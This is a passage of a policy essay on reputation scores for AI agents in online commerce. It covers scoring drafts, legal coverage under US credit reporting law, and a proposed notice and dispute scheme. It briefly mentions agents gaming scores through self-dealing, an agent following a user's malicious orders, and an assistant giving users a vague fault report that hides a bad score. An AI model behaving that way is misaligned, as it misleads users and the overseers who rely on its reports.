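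This formula gives newcomers low scores. An agent that completes ten tasks and ten transactions without a failure has 160 points. A marketplace would hold back about $872 of a $1,000 payment to that agent until delivery, compared with $250 for an agent with a perfect score. But every bad result drops out of the score after 90 days, which is a much clearer expiry rule than AGTP-TRUST has.

Stone also advises marketplaces to tell agents that their transactions feed a public score, to get their consent, and to give them access to their data. The draft refers readers to section 11.3 for appeals, but section 11 ends at 11.2. The same secret key signs and verifies certificates, so any marketplace that can verify a certificate could also forge one. The draft expired in September 2026.

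A public formula also shows cheats how to raise their scores. Stone lists known tricks such as choosing easy tasks, making many tiny transactions and selling to accounts that the operator secretly controls.

### Several records in place of one number

Both formulas still produce a single number, which may hide what an agent is good at. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) compares two agents competing to check a financial program for security flaws. The first has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, but only ten security tasks, which automated scanners checked. The second has completed 50 debugging tasks with an 88% success rate and 30 security tasks with an 85% success rate, and human experts checked the security work. A single score would probably favor the first agent, but the second is the better choice if the buyer looks only at security work and gives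 more weight to expert checks.

Splitting an agent's record leaves fewer tasks in each part, which makes each score less certain. A 92% success rate over 500 tasks has a margin of error of about two percentage points, but with an 85% success rate over 30 tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 94%. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that newcomers are an unsolved problem, and their framework is a design without test results. Its records do include a useful field for later disputes and reversals, which AGTP-TRUST lacks.

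*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) suggests replacing the score with a portfolio of signed credentials, each for one skill, such as translating legal documents. It also raises the problem of Maria and Tom, who used the same assistant for very different purposes. A reliable agent may unfairly lose its reputation by following a user's malicious instructions, so the paper calls for audits that separate the agent's failures from the user's orders. A translation credential would not make that distinction by itself, since Tom could use an excellent translator to write scam letters.

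HUMAN Security at first seemed to reject scoring altogether. Its *AgenticTrust* (2025) introduced the company's product with the claim that "trust is not a score, a label, or a rule" but a continuing decision. Thirteen months later Guhathakurta (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agent Trust*, called the company's high, medium and low ratings a "Trust Level score". The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the company objected mainly to judging an agent once and for all. It still reviews its ratings continuously and lets each site decide separately about logins, checkout and other actions.

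Every agent starts at the medium level in this system, so new agents aren't treated as suspicious by default. HUMAN Security's documentation lists ways to earn a higher level but describes no procedure for disputing a low one.

### Is an agent's score a consumer report?

If American credit reporting law covered agent scores, it would supply most of what AGTP-TRUST leaves out. The law applies to consumer reports, which the U.S. Code defines through several elements. We can consider how these might apply to two agents, one that orders vegetables for a restaurant chain and Maria's assistant. This time, the issuer keeps a separate record for Maria's account, including canceled orders and disputed payments.

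| Element | The restaurant chain's agent | Maria's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The information concerns a consumer, meaning an individual | No | Yes, if the issuer can reasonably link it to her |
| It bears on creditworthiness, character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life | No, it concerns software and a company | Partly; disputed payments reflect her conduct, but the speed of the agent's clicks doesn't |
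| It comes from a firm that regularly gathers or evaluates information on consumers to supply such reports to others | Not if the firm covers only businesses | Probably, if the firm sells such records to shops |
| Someone uses it, or expects to, in deciding whether she qualifies for credit, insurance, a job or another listed purpose | No, the purchase is for a business | Yes for a loan; uncertain for an ordinary purchase |
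| It goes beyond the reporting firm's own dealings with her | Makes no difference here | Yes, if the evidence comes from many shops |

The restaurant chain's agent fails at the first element. Maria's case depends largely on how the issuer keeps its records. The FTC's *40 Years of Experience with the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2011), a staff interpretation without the force of law, gives the example of a warning about an online payment based on its time, place and amount. If the warning comes from comparison with general data and doesn't refer to an individual, it is not a consumer report. A score shared by a million users of an assistant looks much like that warning. But a consumer report doesn't have to name Maria, so replacing her name with an account number would not help the issuer.

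The purpose is harder to establish. Maria's best argument relies on the clause in the U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports* about business needs in transactions that the consumer initiates. FTC staff use this clause to cover reports about bad checks, and buying a train ticket seems just as clearly a transaction that she initiates. But a court that followed the California ruling on returned goods would probably reject her claim.

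A site might also argue that the assistant, not Maria, started the transaction. The appeals court's decision on Amazon and Comet would help her. It concerned hacking laws, but the judges treated the customer as the visitor and the assistant as the customer's tool.

If the score were a consumer report, blocking the purchase would normally be an adverse action, which the U.S. Code defines to include any decision against a consumer's interests in a transaction the consumer initiated. The site would then have to give Maria the same notice the law requires for a refused borrower, and she could dispute the record.

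This question may soon matter in practice, because Experian, one of the bureaus on Hood's list, announced a service in April 2026. Experian (2026) describes a registry that scores agents on their behavior and a lasting link between a verified person, their devices and their agents. Shops can use the scores to approve, challenge or block an agent, according to Experian's *Trust is the foundation of agentic commerce*. The company promises consumers visibility and control, but neither page describes how they could correct an agent's score.

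The link to a verified person would let Experian keep Maria's record separate from Tom's. It would also make the law more likely to cover her record. An issuer that wants to avoid the law therefore has a reason to score only the product, which would penalize Maria for what Tom did.

For company agents, the order that ended the Dun & Bradstreet case is a better model. The FTC required the company to investigate disputed information or delete it, meet deadlines that depended on the complexity of the case, tell the business the result and give it free access to the revised information. The National Law Review's *FTC Finalizes Order Against Leading Provider of Business Credit Reports* points out that such duties are more typical of cases under the credit reporting law, but that the FTC imposed them under its general powers over unfair and deceptive practices.

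The order binds only Dun & Bradstreet, and it came after years of complaints. The FTC later accused the company of violating other parts of the order, on product claims and subscription renewals, and reached a further settlement.

### What a notice for agents could contain

A lender sends one letter to one applicant. When a site blocks an agent, three parties may need to know, and they need different things:

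| Recipient | When | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Immediately | What the site refused, who issued the score, reason codes in a standard format, and what the agent may do next |
| Operator | Within a day, with similar cases grouped together | The software version, dates and evidence, and how to dispute them |
| User | When the task fails | A plain sentence on what happened, another way to complete the task, and whom to contact |

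The agent needs its message first because it may be able to solve the problem at once, for example by asking Maria to approve the payment. It could also pass Maria's message on to her, so the site would not need her email address. But an operator might prefer its assistant to report a vague technical fault rather than a bad score, so Maria should be able to use a reference number to look up the refusal herself.

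Some of the necessary identification already exists. FinTech Global's *Experian adds Akamai to AI agent trust ecosystem* (2026) describes KYAPay, a protocol for agent payments that gives developers a consistent way to identify themselves, the platform and the user. The site would still have to disclose some facts to one party and not another. If Maria's disputed payments lowered the score, she should get the details, but the operator should not.

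The reasons have to be more specific than AGTP-TRUST's dimensions. "Behavioral history" could mean that an agent overspent its budget or that it is new, and the operator would have to repair the software in the first case and wait in the second. A useful reason would be "bought duplicate tickets in 14 of 900 orders, version 3.1, November 2 to 9", which the operator can check against its own logs and use to fix the fault. If the formula combines its inputs in a complicated way, the issuer also has to choose a method for picking the main reasons, as lenders do.

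The notice should also identify whose record the site used. If Maria learns that the score covers everyone who uses the assistant, she can ask the site to judge her account separately. The notice should also specify whether the refusal was due to a low score or a fixed rule. Otherwise, an operator could spend weeks improving its agent's score for a site that admits no agents.

How much time the operator should get to respond depends on the danger. The U.S. Code normally requires an employer to give someone a copy of a consumer report before rejecting them because of it. An issuer could likewise send its evidence to the operator, say, five days before lowering a score for duplicate purchases. But if the agent were emptying customers' accounts, the issuer should lower the score immediately and hear the operator afterwards.

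Corrections could spread much faster than in credit reporting. If relying parties follow AGTP-TRUST's limits, they would stop using an old score for purchases after 30 seconds and for everything else within a day. The issuer would still need to correct the underlying record, or the next score would repeat the mistake.

A person should review the case if the operator disputes the evidence or if the user has lost something important, such as a medical appointment. The reviewer needs access to the records and the power to change the result. The issuer can correct its own file, but only the site can reconsider its cutoff or make an exception for Maria.

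### Attackers, volume and software without interests

The usual argument for secrecy in fraud detection is that explaining a decision helps thieves avoid detection next time. This argument is stronger for agents than for borrowers, because a malicious agent could read a standard reason code, change its behavior and return within a second, much faster than a thief could respond to a letter. It could also do this thousands of times.

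Withholding reasons does little to hide some rules, though. If a site blocks agents above some limit between 1 and 1,000 requests an hour, an attacker who sees only which tests fail can find the limit in about ten tests by halving the range each time. Reasons help an attacker more when a site checks 30 different signals, because a code that names the signal behind a block saves the attacker from testing them all. As with fraud scores, the site could describe recorded incidents, such as the duplicate tickets, but keep cutoffs and easily avoided signals secret. It could also limit detailed evidence to operators that have proved their identity.

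Sometimes even the incident has to stay secret for a while. American law has a precedent in government hiring. An agency may skip the advance notice during a national security investigation if its head finds in writing that notice would cause one of several listed harms, such as the destruction of evidence. Once the reason for secrecy ends, the agency must give the person the report, with classified parts removed, and notice of the adverse action. An issuer tracking an attack could follow the same steps. An outside body would have to check the issuer's written findings, because otherwise the issuer might call every case an attack to justify secrecy.

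Even a large site could handle the notices with a small staff. Suppose it receives 10 million agent requests a day and blocks 2% of them. Software can attach reason codes to all 200,000 refusals. If the blocked agents belong to 400 operators, the site sends each operator one summary a day. Suppose operators dispute 5% of the summaries, and each dispute takes half an hour to review. Suppose also that one refusal in 1,000 leads to a user complaint, which takes ten minutes. The site would then have about 43 hours of work a day, enough for six full-time reviewers.

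These numbers are invented, and an attacker could ruin them by creating 10,000 operators that dispute everything, much as some credit repair firms dispute every bad mark in a file. Requiring operators to identify themselves would help. A small deposit that the issuer returns unless the dispute is plainly false would also help, although it would discourage some honest operators from filing disputes.

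The last objection is that software has no interests to protect. Even if that is true, Maria still misses her train, the operator loses a customer and the site loses a sale. American law already requires lenders to give companies reasons for refusing credit, whether or not a company can suffer. The objection does justify limits on the duty. A site need not send a notice when it blocks an anonymous program and cannot identify anyone the program acts for, and a bare reason code is enough if the user can easily open the same page in a browser.

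A duty to explain scores could also lead small sites to ban all agents if complying costs too much. A site that bans all agents can explain itself in one standard sentence, while a site that admits most of them has to keep evidence and answer disputes. Complying would cost sites less if the issuer, which has the evidence, prepared the reasons and handled disputes about its records.
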